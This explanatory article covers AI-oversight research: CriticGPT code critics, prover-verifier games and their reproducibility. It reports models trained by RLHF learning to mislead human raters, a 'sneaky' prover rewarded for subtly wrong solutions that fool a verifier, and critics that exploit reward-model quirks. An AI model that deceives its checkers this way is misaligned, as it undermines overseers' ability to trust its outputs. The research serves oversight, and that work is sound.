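# Critic Models and Prover-Verifier Training: What Outside Researchers Could Build On

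## Why labs train models to check other models

A critic model takes a question and an answer and writes a critique of the answer's errors. Prover-verifier training teaches a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker model can check. Both methods are meant to help people judge the output of AI systems, and OpenAI published a version of each in 2024. CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, came out on June 27, and the prover-verifier work, which deals with grade-school math problems, followed on July 17.

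The two methods respond to the same weakness in how companies train chatbots. That training depends on people rating answers, and people miss errors.

### Training on human ratings

A language model fresh from its first stage of training predicts the next word of a text, which is a different thing from doing what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to close the gap. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the standard account. They first trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on example answers that contractors had written. The feedback part then has three steps:

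1. The model produces several answers to the same prompt.
2. Contractors rank the answers.
3. The researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Its training usually assumes that if two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), a person prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's rankings. Labs need the reward model because people are too slow to score every answer the language model tries in the last step of training. A team of about 40 contractors can rank answers to only some tens of thousands of prompts. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter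 model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct, which may take several experts with no time limit to establish; the verdict of an ordinary rater in a hurry; and the reward model's prediction of that verdict. RLHF trains a model to raise only the predicted verdict. As long as raters judge well, correctness rises too. But where raters overlook subtle errors or favor long, confident answers, the reward model learns the same habit, and a wrong answer that looks right earns as much reward as a correct one.

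Human raters miss many flaws even when the task is easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes a test with summaries that take about ten minutes to evaluate. Writers planted an important but subtle flaw in some of them, and unaided evaluators found it 27 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler and harder to catch as it becomes more accurate, and describes this as a fundamental limitation of RLHF.

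It is less clear whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to check a model's answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, yet people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on the stories and 18 points more often on the programs. Other researchers later reran part of the story experiment, fixed faults in its setup and got the opposite result. They still accept the general mechanism, but the size of the effect in ordinary training remains in doubt.

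### Two ways to help the rater

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI outputs they could not reliably judge on their own. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) discusses three families of these methods: critique, prover-verifier games, and debate, in which two models argue before a judge.

With a critic, the rater sees the answer together with a list of its supposed problems. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a programming task. A user wants a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code gets the file's full path and checks whether it starts with "/safedir". The function therefore also opens "/safedir_private/notes.txt", which is outside the directory but starts with the same characters. The code still looks right and passes the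 obvious tests, since it opens "/safedir/notes.txt" and refuses files whose paths start differently.

CriticGPT's comment on the faulty line mentions similarly named directories and symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. It recommends Python's commonpath function. A rater who would have passed over the line can now test the complaint in a minute, but still has to think about the recommendation. Because commonpath compares paths folder by folder, it handles the similar names, but a symbolic link inside "/safedir" still passes the check unless the code first works out where the link leads. CriticGPT also commented on other lines of the same program, and McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated how serious those issues were. Elsewhere it reported a hallucinated bug, meaning one that does not exist.

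Labs train critics on the assumption that confirming a bug is easier than finding one. This seems safe in the file example. It is weaker when an error is spread across many parts of a program, or when a task is so complex that even an expert with a critic's help cannot evaluate it. OpenAI lists both as limitations. McAleese and colleagues also assumed that better ratings lead to a better model. They did not test this because running the full RLHF process with and without critics would have cost too much. Nevertheless, OpenAI was starting to bring such critics into its rating work when it announced CriticGPT.

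Prover-verifier training changes the model that writes the answers, not the rater. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from their finding that a model rewarded only for correct final answers to math problems became more accurate but harder to follow. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they checked such solutions. In this work, legibility means how well people can tell whether a solution is correct by reading it.

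OpenAI's example is a word problem that asks for the age of Shawna's father. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. Before the new training, the model gave Shawna's age as 3² = 9, which is correct, but the reader has to work out that the square stands for three times three. After five rounds of training, the model restated each fact from the problem before using it.

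The method trains one model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier, a much smaller model, scores as likely to be correct. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores as likely to be correct. The verifier then trains on the new incorrect solutions, and another round begins. An early sneaky solution to the age problem makes an obvious error, stating that 5 times 9 is 36. A later one assumes Shawna is five times as old as Aliya and arrives at 75. Every multiplication in it is correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will accept it.

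A solution is checkable, roughly, if the verifier accepts it when it is correct and a similar prover cannot fool the verifier with wrong solutions. Solutions that a small model can check are not guaranteed to be easy for people to check, and Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility seemed to carry over to people.

Training a critic requires many human ratings, but it can in principle work on open-ended tasks without an answer key. The prover-verifier game needs problems with known answers but no human ratings during training. Kirchner and colleagues suggested combining the methods by using the sneaky prover, which might supply the subtly wrong answers that critics train on. For CriticGPT, those answers came mostly from contractors who inserted bugs by hand.

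### Where the methods came from

Critics of this kind go back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, also at OpenAI. The team trained models on human-written critiques of summaries that each covered one aspect of a short text. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. In deliberately misleading summaries, the critiques raised the share of planted flaws that people found from 27 to 45 percent.

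Saunders and colleagues also found that a model was better at telling that an answer has a flaw than at describing the flaw in words, and the gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. This is troubling for oversight because a rater cannot use a flaw that the model detects but cannot explain. CriticGPT keeps the basic 2022 design, in which a model takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, and adds RLHF, a larger model and real programming tasks. Saunders and colleagues released their training data, including tens of thousands of human-written critiques and related judgments, but OpenAI kept CriticGPT's data private.

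Prover-verifier games began outside OpenAI. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, were at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and they took the idea from the theory of computation. There, a powerful prover that nobody trusts sends a message to a trusted verifier with little computing power. The verifier has to decide whether the answer to some question is yes. A good verifier has two properties:

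- Completeness: if the true answer is yes, some prover can always convince the verifier of it.
- Soundness: if the true answer is no, no prover can trick the verifier into a yes.

Anil and colleagues asked whether neural networks would arrive at such an arrangement through training. They rewarded the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not that was correct, and the verifier for being right. If the prover must choose its strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information about the answer. But if the verifier chooses first, before either side sees the particular problem, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly the complete and sound ones.

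In one of their toy tasks, the verifier had to determine the color of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid while looking at only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover for the location. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier's yes answers stayed correct. When they ran the same test on a verifier trained only with a cooperative prover, every yes answer the new prover got from it was wrong. This result is the best argument for including an adversary in training, though a grid of colored squares is very different from written mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to language models and had the verifier judge a written solution instead of classifying an input.

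Both 2024 papers came from OpenAI's superalignment group, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its scalable oversight team wrote the CriticGPT paper, and its Games team wrote the prover-verifier paper. The CriticGPT paper lists Jan Leike, who had managed the superalignment team, as a former OpenAI employee. The prover-verifier paper lists Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda, three of its six authors, as former employees.

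### Artifacts, and what it means to repeat a study

Anyone who wants to build on work like this needs its artifacts, the usable products of a study besides the paper. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from ACM, the main professional society for computing, defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated. The four kinds that matter for critics and provers are the code, the data, the trained weights (the numbers that make up a finished model, without which nobody else can run it) and the human judgments, such as contractors' ratings of critiques.

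ACM calls a result reproduced when an independent group obtains it again using the original team's artifacts, and replicated when the group uses artifacts it developed independently. Extending a method means applying it to a new task, kind of model or question. ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduce" and "replicate" in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains, so older texts may use them the other way round. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report from the NeurIPS conference, uses different definitions. It calls work replicable if the data change and the analysis stays the same, and generalizable if both change. An outsider who rebuilds CriticGPT from an open model, new code and new contractors is replicating it by ACM's definition and testing its generalizability by the NeurIPS report's.

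The dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment shows what access to artifacts makes possible. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend the work by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They started by rerunning the released code on the story task and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped. They also noticed that their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

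The cause was in the code, which cut the stories so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could process them, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during RLHF.

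They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their own control run does not fully support this. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern still did not return, so the older model or the prompting must have played some part. The original authors reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, that RLHF software commonly cuts long texts and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to read it. Many raters fit that description, but the original paper mentioned neither choice, and readers could not have discovered them without the code.

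Chandna and colleagues had the code, but their check was still partial. They tested one of the two reward models for the story task, looked only briefly at the programming task, and did not repeat the human evaluations. Each run on full-length stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and their academic budget allowed only one run at a time.

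## What the two papers disclosed and what they withheld

Chandna and colleagues could trace a surprising result to a fault in the setup because the original team had released its code. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for CriticGPT or the prover-verifier game, because OpenAI released no trained weights, training code or individual human judgments with either paper. Both papers do describe their methods in enough detail that an outsider could follow most of the steps with other models and data.

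The two tables below sort the parts of each study by how much an outsider can obtain. "Partly given" means the paper describes an item but leaves out some of the text or numbers needed to copy it.

### CriticGPT

| Part of the study | Given | Partly given | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Procedure for inserting bugs; rule for selecting code answers; text lengths | Three sample critiques, on questions from another study | The questions, answers, inserted bugs and critiques |
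| Human ratings | Rating form | Agreement between raters, as charts | Individual ratings; detailed guidance on using the form |
| Prompt | | Account of how the team adjusted it | Text of the prompt |
| Models | GPT-4 family | Sizes as fractions of GPT-4's pretraining compute | Absolute sizes; weights of the critic and the reward model |
| Training | Order of the steps; name of the algorithm | Data mix for the reward model, in words | Learning rates and most other settings; code |
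| Search for the best critique | Number of candidates at each stage; selection formula | Bonus for longer critiques, as percentiles | Code |

The work of the contractors is the best documented part. McAleese and colleagues explain how contractors inserted bugs, wrote up each one as if they had found it in a code review, and then compared critiques of the altered program. They also print the rating form. Its six questions, each with a scale from 1 to 7, ask whether the critique

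- points out the specified bug,
- misses any severe problem,
- contains a nitpick,
- contains a fake problem,
- is concise, and
- is better or worse than the other critiques.

The paper omits further instructions that contractors received about what each question and score meant. Raters agreed far more often on whether a critique mentioned the specified bug than on whether it contained a nitpick, so a new team of raters would most need the missing guidance for questions like the one about nitpicks.

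The search settings are exact, but they depend on a reward model that outsiders don't have. For each program, the search generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest sum of the reward model's score and a bonus for every passage of code that the critique comments on. A new reward model will have its own scale of scores, so anyone rebuilding the system has to set the size of the bonus again. McAleese and colleagues make this easier by describing how the bonus affects the critiques. They tried four values, matched to different percentiles of critique length, and the standard version of CriticGPT uses the middle of the range, which gives four commented passages on average.

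CriticGPT's reward model was trained on all of the critique comparisons and as much of OpenAI's ordinary ChatGPT rating data as the compute budget allowed. Outside researchers can substitute public ratings of chatbot answers, but they cannot tell how much of CriticGPT's performance came from the ChatGPT data, because the CriticGPT paper does not give the proportions of the two datasets.

McAleese and colleagues estimate, by rough extrapolation, that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT did before the search step. They plot compute relative to GPT-4's but don't state GPT-4's compute, so outside researchers can't place an open model on the same chart.

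The three sample critiques show CriticGPT's style but reveal little about its training data. The samples use questions from an outside study of insecure code, and human participants in that study wrote two of the three programs.

### The prover-verifier game

| Part of the study | Given | Partly given | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Definitions, theorem and proof | | |
| Math problems | Public set of grade-school problems | Method for generating more, by reference to another paper | The 100,000 synthetic problems |
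| Objectives | Verifier loss; three reward functions | | |
| Prompts | Full text for both roles and for the starting model | | |
| Models | GPT-4 family | Sizes of prover and verifier relative to each other | Absolute sizes; weights |
| Training | Order of the rounds; stopping rules | Names of the settings the team used or tuned | Values of most settings; code |
| Human study | Time limit, instructions, sample task, rules for excluding data | Average results, as charts | The 15,983 individual judgments |

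Kirchner and colleagues disclose more of what someone would need to rebuild their work. Readers can check their theorem by hand. The paper includes the full prompts, including the passage that makes the prover sneaky. In that passage, the researchers ask the model for a subtle flaw as a "study aid", forbid it to point the flaw out, and threaten negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or the final answer stays the same.

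Kirchner and colleagues state that they minimize the verifier's loss, but its main term is missing a minus sign. As printed, the term is the logarithm of the probability that the verifier ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one, which training should increase. Anyone who minimized the loss as printed would train a verifier to prefer incorrect solutions.

The training settings are the least well documented part of the work. Kirchner and colleagues used OpenAI's ChatGPT defaults for the optimizer, the learning rate and the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but did not report the values. They also did not report the setting they tuned most, which was the share of the verifier's training solutions that comes from each earlier round. They chose it for one size of verifier and reused it for the others.

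Without OpenAI's default settings, outside researchers will find failed training runs hard to interpret. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, training went badly when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, and again when the two were equally large. They suspect that poorly chosen settings were not the cause of either failure, but could not rule this out. An outsider whose run collapses will have the same doubt, and also won't know whether OpenAI's defaults would have prevented the collapse.

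OpenAI withheld the absolute sizes of its models, but this matters less for the prover-verifier paper than for CriticGPT because the theory of the game concerns the gap between prover and verifier. OpenAI puts that gap at about three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute in the main experiment. Outside researchers can aim for the same ratio with open models, although a verifier trained with a thousandth of a modest prover's compute may be too weak to judge anything.

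The starting models are also private. Both prover and verifier began with light training on math texts, including some problems from the public training set. But Kirchner and colleagues saw similar dynamics when they repeated the procedure with models without this training, so outside researchers can probably substitute a different starting model safely.

The synthetic problems are harder to assess. ChatGPT generated them, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that some of the answers could be wrong. In a preliminary comparison, though, verifiers trained on synthetic problems did about as well as those trained on real ones. The prompt for the starting model contains two worked examples, and the answer to one is that someone's mother is 126.5 years old. The arithmetic is correct, but the problem makes no sense. The paper does not give that example's source. With the full set, outsiders could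 count how many of the 100,000 problems have similar defects.

Another team could repeat the human study with its own raters, following the published instructions almost word for word, but it cannot reanalyze the original judgments. Kirchner and colleagues had 75 raters and excluded four whose accuracy was no better than chance. They also dropped every problem for which the prover had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions. Both choices are reasonable, but measuring how much they affected the averages would require the individual judgments.

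The paper contains no link to code or data, and two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI's page about the work still offered no code, data or weights.

### How much data CriticGPT needed

McAleese and colleagues do not state how many questions or critiques they collected, but they give the total and average length of each kind of text in the training data, in tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). Dividing the total by the average gives the number of texts. The figures come in two rows, "unmodified" for programs as ChatGPT wrote them and "tampered" for programs with inserted bugs.

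| Texts | Total tokens | Average tokens | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, unmodified | 528,000 | 92.45 | 5,700 |
| Model critiques, unmodified | 5.2 million | 225.55 | 23,100 |
| Questions, tampered | 798,900 | 109.58 | 7,300 |
| Model critiques, tampered | 6.8 million | 310.36 | 21,900 |
| Human critiques, tampered | 916,000 | 125.89 | 7,300 |

The dataset therefore held about 13,000 questions, 45,000 model critiques and 7,300 human critiques. These ratios appear consistent with the described procedure, in which contractors compared three model critiques and one human critique for each tampered question. Unmodified questions have four model critiques each and no human one, so contractors saw four critiques at once for those as well.

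If the team used some questions in more than one comparison, 13,000 is the number of comparisons, and there were fewer distinct questions. There may be well over 7,300 inserted bugs, since contractors could put several into one program.

McAleese and colleagues write that the large majority of their training data came from tampering, but by this estimate, tampered programs account for 56 percent of the questions and slightly less than half of the model critiques. They may have counted differently or given the tampered data more weight in training.

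The proportion of training code with inserted bugs affects the cost, because inserting bugs takes skilled labor. McAleese and colleagues report that critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, but they based this on automatic ratings by GPT-4 and gave no figures. Their published results include no tests of intermediate proportions.

The paper does not report how long tampering took, but contractors needed a median of about 50 minutes to write an ordinary critique. If altering a program and describing the bugs took as long, 7,300 programs would need about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. That is a lot of work for a university group, though not for a company. This rough estimate excludes the time spent rating critiques and the ChatGPT ratings that went into the reward model.

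### The reason for keeping the data private

McAleese and colleagues write in an appendix on future directions that they worked with production ChatGPT data and "therefore have not released our dataset". Almost all of their questions and answers came from the process OpenAI used to collect ratings for ChatGPT.

The stated reason explains why the questions and answers are missing, along with critiques that quote them. It explains the other omissions less well. The critic's prompt and the detailed guidance for raters would presumably reveal nothing about anyone's conversations with ChatGPT. Withholding the weights is easier to justify, because a model can memorize parts of its training data and these weights belonged to a commercial GPT-4 model, but the stated reason does not mention the weights.

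Security was not the stated reason either. McAleese and colleagues consider that attackers could use strong bug finders, but conclude that CriticGPT was not good enough to change the balance between attackers and defenders.

Kirchner and colleagues give no reason for what they withheld. Their problems came from a public dataset and from ChatGPT's own output, and their raters judged solutions to questions about things such as frogs and firewood, so the argument from production data does not apply. Commercial reasons may well explain withholding the weights and the default training settings, but it is hard to see how they explain withholding the 15,983 judgments.

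### Earlier and comparable releases

OpenAI's researchers had released more in earlier work. Saunders and colleagues published all the data behind their final models for critiquing summaries, with separate files for the summaries, the critiques and the judgments of whether a critique was helpful. The texts came from short stories, Wikipedia and web pages, so the team did not face the problem of production data. They also released the deliberately misleading summaries from their experiments, along with the flaws the writers had intended. These are a public counterpart to CriticGPT's inserted bugs, but for prose instead of code.

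In 2023 another OpenAI team released 800,000 human judgments on individual steps of model-written solutions to math problems. It also released the instructions for raters, the code for grading final answers and up to 1,860 scored solutions for each test problem. Because the files included the scores, outsiders could recompute the main comparison without the verifier models. Three of the prover-verifier paper's six authors had worked on that project. A similar release for the 2024 prover-verifier study would have contained the solutions, the verifier's scores and the raters' verdicts.

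The superalignment group released code with its first paper, on whether weak models can supervise strong ones. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) announced the code along with a $10 million grant program for outside researchers. Kirchner and Leike were among its authors, and Chen contributed. In notes to the code, the team describes it as not well tested and explains that its settings differ from those in the paper. It gave similar results when the gap between the models was large and users averaged over several runs. Outsiders could still start experimenting at once, whereas the same group published the prover-verifier paper seven months later without any code.

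Outside OpenAI, the closest comparison is the RLHF study by Wen and colleagues, who released their code. Researchers who later developed a variant of the prover-verifier game also published their experiment code. Full release is rare in this field, but releasing only the paper was not the norm for such work, even at OpenAI.

OpenAI's commercial models set a lower standard for disclosure. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores what the company disclosed about its o3 and o4-mini models. On the 20 items about training data, OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. It earned none for the instructions it gives to people who create data, the size of the data, or access by outside parties. Compared with that, a printed rating form and a complete set of rater instructions are substantial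 disclosures. But research papers exist so that others can check and extend the work, so it is fairer to judge the two 2024 papers against other research.

### Whether OpenAI deployed CriticGPT

In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on production data by running it over a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked as flawless. They do not claim that ChatGPT was retrained on the results, which contractors reviewed wherever CriticGPT had flagged a problem. Many people mistakenly believe that OpenAI used CriticGPT itself to train ChatGPT. The mistake is easy to make because the experiment used ChatGPT's training data and the contractors came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers.

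In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT-like models" into its rating process and that it planned to scale up the research and put it into practice. Both statements concern future work, and the first refers to models like CriticGPT, not necessarily CriticGPT itself.

OpenAI researchers were more direct in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025). They credit CriticGPT with shaping their methods, but add that it was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Trębacz was in a good position to judge because she had devised CriticGPT's search procedure. The post introduces a different reviewer, which can read a whole code repository and run programs.

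McAleese and colleagues listed CriticGPT's limits in 2024. It saw one short piece of code at a time, mostly Python, and could not look at other files. Consistent with these limits, Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer with access to the repository and the ability to run code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

They were writing about reviews for working programmers, however, not about help for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. A model based on CriticGPT may have entered the rating process after June 2024, but neither statement shows whether one did. An outsider who rebuilds CriticGPT from the paper will have a research prototype, and should not expect it to perform like the code reviewers that OpenAI later put into use.

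## Rebuilding the code critic step by step

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT in six steps. They selected code answers, had contractors insert bugs, collected ratings of critiques, trained a reward model on those ratings, trained the critic to score well with the reward model, and added a search for the best critique. An outsider can follow the same steps with an open model. The training and search mainly take computing power. The earlier steps relied on ChatGPT's traffic and paid programmers, which are harder to replace.

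### Choosing the code

The team kept an answer from ChatGPT's rating process if at least half of its lines were Python, then discarded everything except its largest block of code. The resulting programs were short. According to McAleese and colleagues, the untouched ones averaged 313 tokens, and only one in twenty was longer than 547.

Outsiders can copy this filter in a few lines of code, but they need another source of programs. One option is public collections of chatbot conversations, which contain the vague and untidy requests that real users make. Programming benchmarks are less realistic, but their tasks come with tests, which can confirm that an inserted bug breaks something and identify programs that a model got wrong on its own.

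*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) started from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python tasks that use common software libraries. The paper dropped 26 tasks whose reference solutions failed the benchmark's own tests, which left 1,114. CriticGPT's data covered roughly 13,000 questions, so to match that, an outsider with one benchmark of this size would have to reuse each task about a dozen times.

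### Inserting the bugs

In the tampering step, contractors added subtle bugs to the programs and wrote a review comment on each. In the file example, a contractor could take a program that compares paths folder by folder, replace that comparison with the check on the starting characters, and write in the comment that the function now also opens files in "/safedir_private".

Contractors also had access to a critic model, and the team asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. This is a mild filter. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each independent attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes in 88 percent of cases, and one that it catches nine times out of ten still passes in 27 percent. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it made the bugs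 noticeably subtler for both the researchers and the critics.

OpenAI updated the contractors' critic twice during data collection. Much of the data was therefore hard for ChatGPT, and much was hard for an early version of CriticGPT. An outside researcher can start with any open model prompted to criticize code, then switch to their own critic after its first round of training.

Edited code may carry traces of the edit, and a critic could learn to spot those instead of the bugs. To check, the team trained classifiers to tell tampered programs from untouched ones. Small models did poorly, which suggests the edits had no simple pattern to detect. Outsiders should run the same test, especially if they insert bugs with software, because automated edits are likely to follow a pattern.

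McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a bug in the program. When a contractor knows of a serious bug, a critique that mentions it is usually better than one that doesn't. A contractor who compares critiques of an untouched program has to verify obscure complaints, work out what all the critiques missed, and resist favoring the better-written one. Many untouched programs also have no serious bug to find.

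Agreement matters because the reward model learns from these choices. Suppose one critique in each pair is better, and each rater independently picks it 60 percent of the time. Two raters then agree in 52 percent of cases, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance, and four in ten choices are wrong. If a known bug raises each rater's accuracy to 90 percent, they agree in 82 percent of cases and only one choice in ten is wrong.

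McAleese and colleagues suspect that critics trained without tampered code did much worse because their ratings were noisy. Their experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that untouched programs contain fewer serious bugs to learn from. An outside researcher could separate the two explanations by training a critic on programs with serious natural bugs that someone has already described.

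### Comparing critiques

After tampering with a program, the same contractor compared three model critiques of it with a fourth consisting of the contractor's own bug descriptions. To produce the model critiques, an outsider has to write a prompt that asks the critic to quote a passage of the program and comment on it. OpenAI's team adjusted its prompt by hand until ChatGPT mostly followed this format.

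Comparing critiques side by side cancels out some differences between strict and lenient raters. A strict rater may give a 3 where a lenient one gives a 5, but both can rank the critiques in the same order. The format also yields more data, since four critiques form six pairs. CriticGPT's roughly 13,000 comparisons could have given its reward model up to 78,000 pairs to learn from, excluding ties.

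OpenAI explains that having the same person insert the bug and rate the critiques made it easy to tell when a critique had caught the bug. But contractors gave their own critiques higher scores than independent raters did. An outsider can avoid this bias by showing the bug description to a second person, who then rates the critiques. This takes more time because the second person has to understand the program first.

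OpenAI's quality control is easier to copy. Contractors explained their ratings in writing and could ask questions in a shared chat channel. More experienced reviewers checked a random 14 percent of the typical contractor's tasks. The critiques came from models of many versions and sizes over several months. An outsider can get similar variety by sampling from several open models, so that the reward model learns from both poor and good critiques.

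### Training the reward model and the critic

The reward model learns to predict how contractors ranked the critiques overall, not only whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug. The team had told contractors to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks, so the score reflects all of these. Outsiders can train an open model on their own comparisons with the pairwise formula used in ordinary RLHF. They can also add public ratings of chatbot answers to the training data.

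OpenAI then trained the critic with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning. It repeats the following cycle:

1. The critic writes critiques of a batch of programs.
2. The reward model scores each critique.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the score it expected for that program. A second network, which trains alongside the critic, supplies the expectation.
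4. The algorithm makes the word choices in better-than-expected critiques more likely and those in worse-than-expected critiques less likely, but only by a limited amount.

The limit keeps one lucky batch from changing the critic too much. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and A be how much better the critique scored than expected. PPO maximizes the smaller of ρA and ρ′A, where ρ′ is ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, if a token in a better-than-expected critique had a probability of 10 percent, raising it above 12 percent doesn't increase the objective any further. Labs usually also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as Kirchner and colleagues did for their prover.

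Outside researchers with little hardware can drop the second network by using GRPO, a related algorithm that Choi and colleagues used. GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and compares each score with the group's average. If four critiques of one program score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, so training makes the first critique more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the other two alone.

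McAleese and colleagues trained the critic only on critique requests from the reward model's dataset. An outsider who does the same should set aside programs from outside that dataset for testing, because a critic can learn to exploit quirks of the reward model while its reward keeps rising. The share of bugs it catches in the separate programs would reveal the problem.

### Searching for the best critique

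The trained critic tends to be cautious and to leave out real problems. Force Sampling Beam Search is OpenAI's way of getting longer critiques from it without many more false complaints. It uses the reward model again, this time without any training:

1. The software starts a critique by typing the mark that opens a quotation from the program. The critic therefore has to pick a passage and comment on it. The software samples n = 4 ways of completing the critique.
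2. The reward model scores the completions, and the software keeps the best k = 2.
3. The software reopens both by removing the end and any closing paragraph that quotes no code. It types the quotation mark again and samples four completions of each.
4. The process continues until there have been d = 4 rounds.

The first round produces 4 critiques, and each of the three later rounds produces 2 × 4 = 8. The total is n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28. The final step ranks all 28 by reward score plus bonus, so a short critique from the first round can still rank first.

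This table shows three of the 28 candidates, with invented scores, and their totals under three bonus sizes. The winning totals are in bold.

| Critique | Quoted passages | Reward score | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.3 | Bonus of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.6 | **1.8** | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| B | 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | **2.4** | 3.6 |
| C | 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | **3.9** |

Critique B scores 0.4 points less than A but quotes two more passages, so it ranks above A once the bonus exceeds 0.2. Critique C ranks first only when the bonus exceeds 0.45. Its low reward score suggests that some of its six comments are nitpicks or hallucinated bugs.

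The bonus affects only the final ranking, not which critiques the search keeps along the way. An outsider can therefore run the search once on a few hundred programs, save the scores, and try different bonuses without generating new critiques. OpenAI's smallest bonus produced critiques with about two quoted passages on average, and its largest produced critiques with about five.

The team tried skipping PPO and applying the search to ordinary ChatGPT, using CriticGPT's reward model. The critiques covered more problems but still contained more false or trivial complaints than the trained critic's.

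### Finding natural errors without a production model

OpenAI could draw on mistakes ChatGPT made while answering real users. An outsider can collect natural errors by having open models solve tasks that come with tests and keeping the solutions that fail. Choi and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b. For each task, they requested up to 16 solutions, stopping when one ran but failed at least one test. They rejected programs that failed for trivial reasons such as a syntax error.

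*Tricky²* (2026), a dataset of programs with both human and model bugs, calls collecting natural model errors at scale "infeasible" and relies on inserted bugs instead. It explains that researchers often can't tell who wrote a piece of code and have limited access to codebases. Those obstacles apply to existing code but not to programs that researchers generate themselves, although the tasks are then less like what ChatGPT users ask for.

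Tests can also mislabel programs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) pairs correct and buggy hardware designs to test how well language models review them. In six of the first 120 pairs, the "buggy" design did the same thing as the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator worked. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models seemed to miss. An outside researcher who trained a critic on such cases would reward it for hallucinating bugs.

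Natural errors are worth collecting because inserted ones differ from them. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT without the search step learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Choi and colleagues compared repair rates on the same 127 tasks and found that GPT-5.2, without seeing test results, repaired 68 percent of the bugs people had inserted into correct programs, but only 20 percent of Qwen's own errors and 17 percent of gpt-oss's. Some of this gap comes from the choice of tasks, since GPT-5.2 solved fewer than half of them from scratch. An inserted bug also leaves most of a working solution in place, which makes the repair easier.

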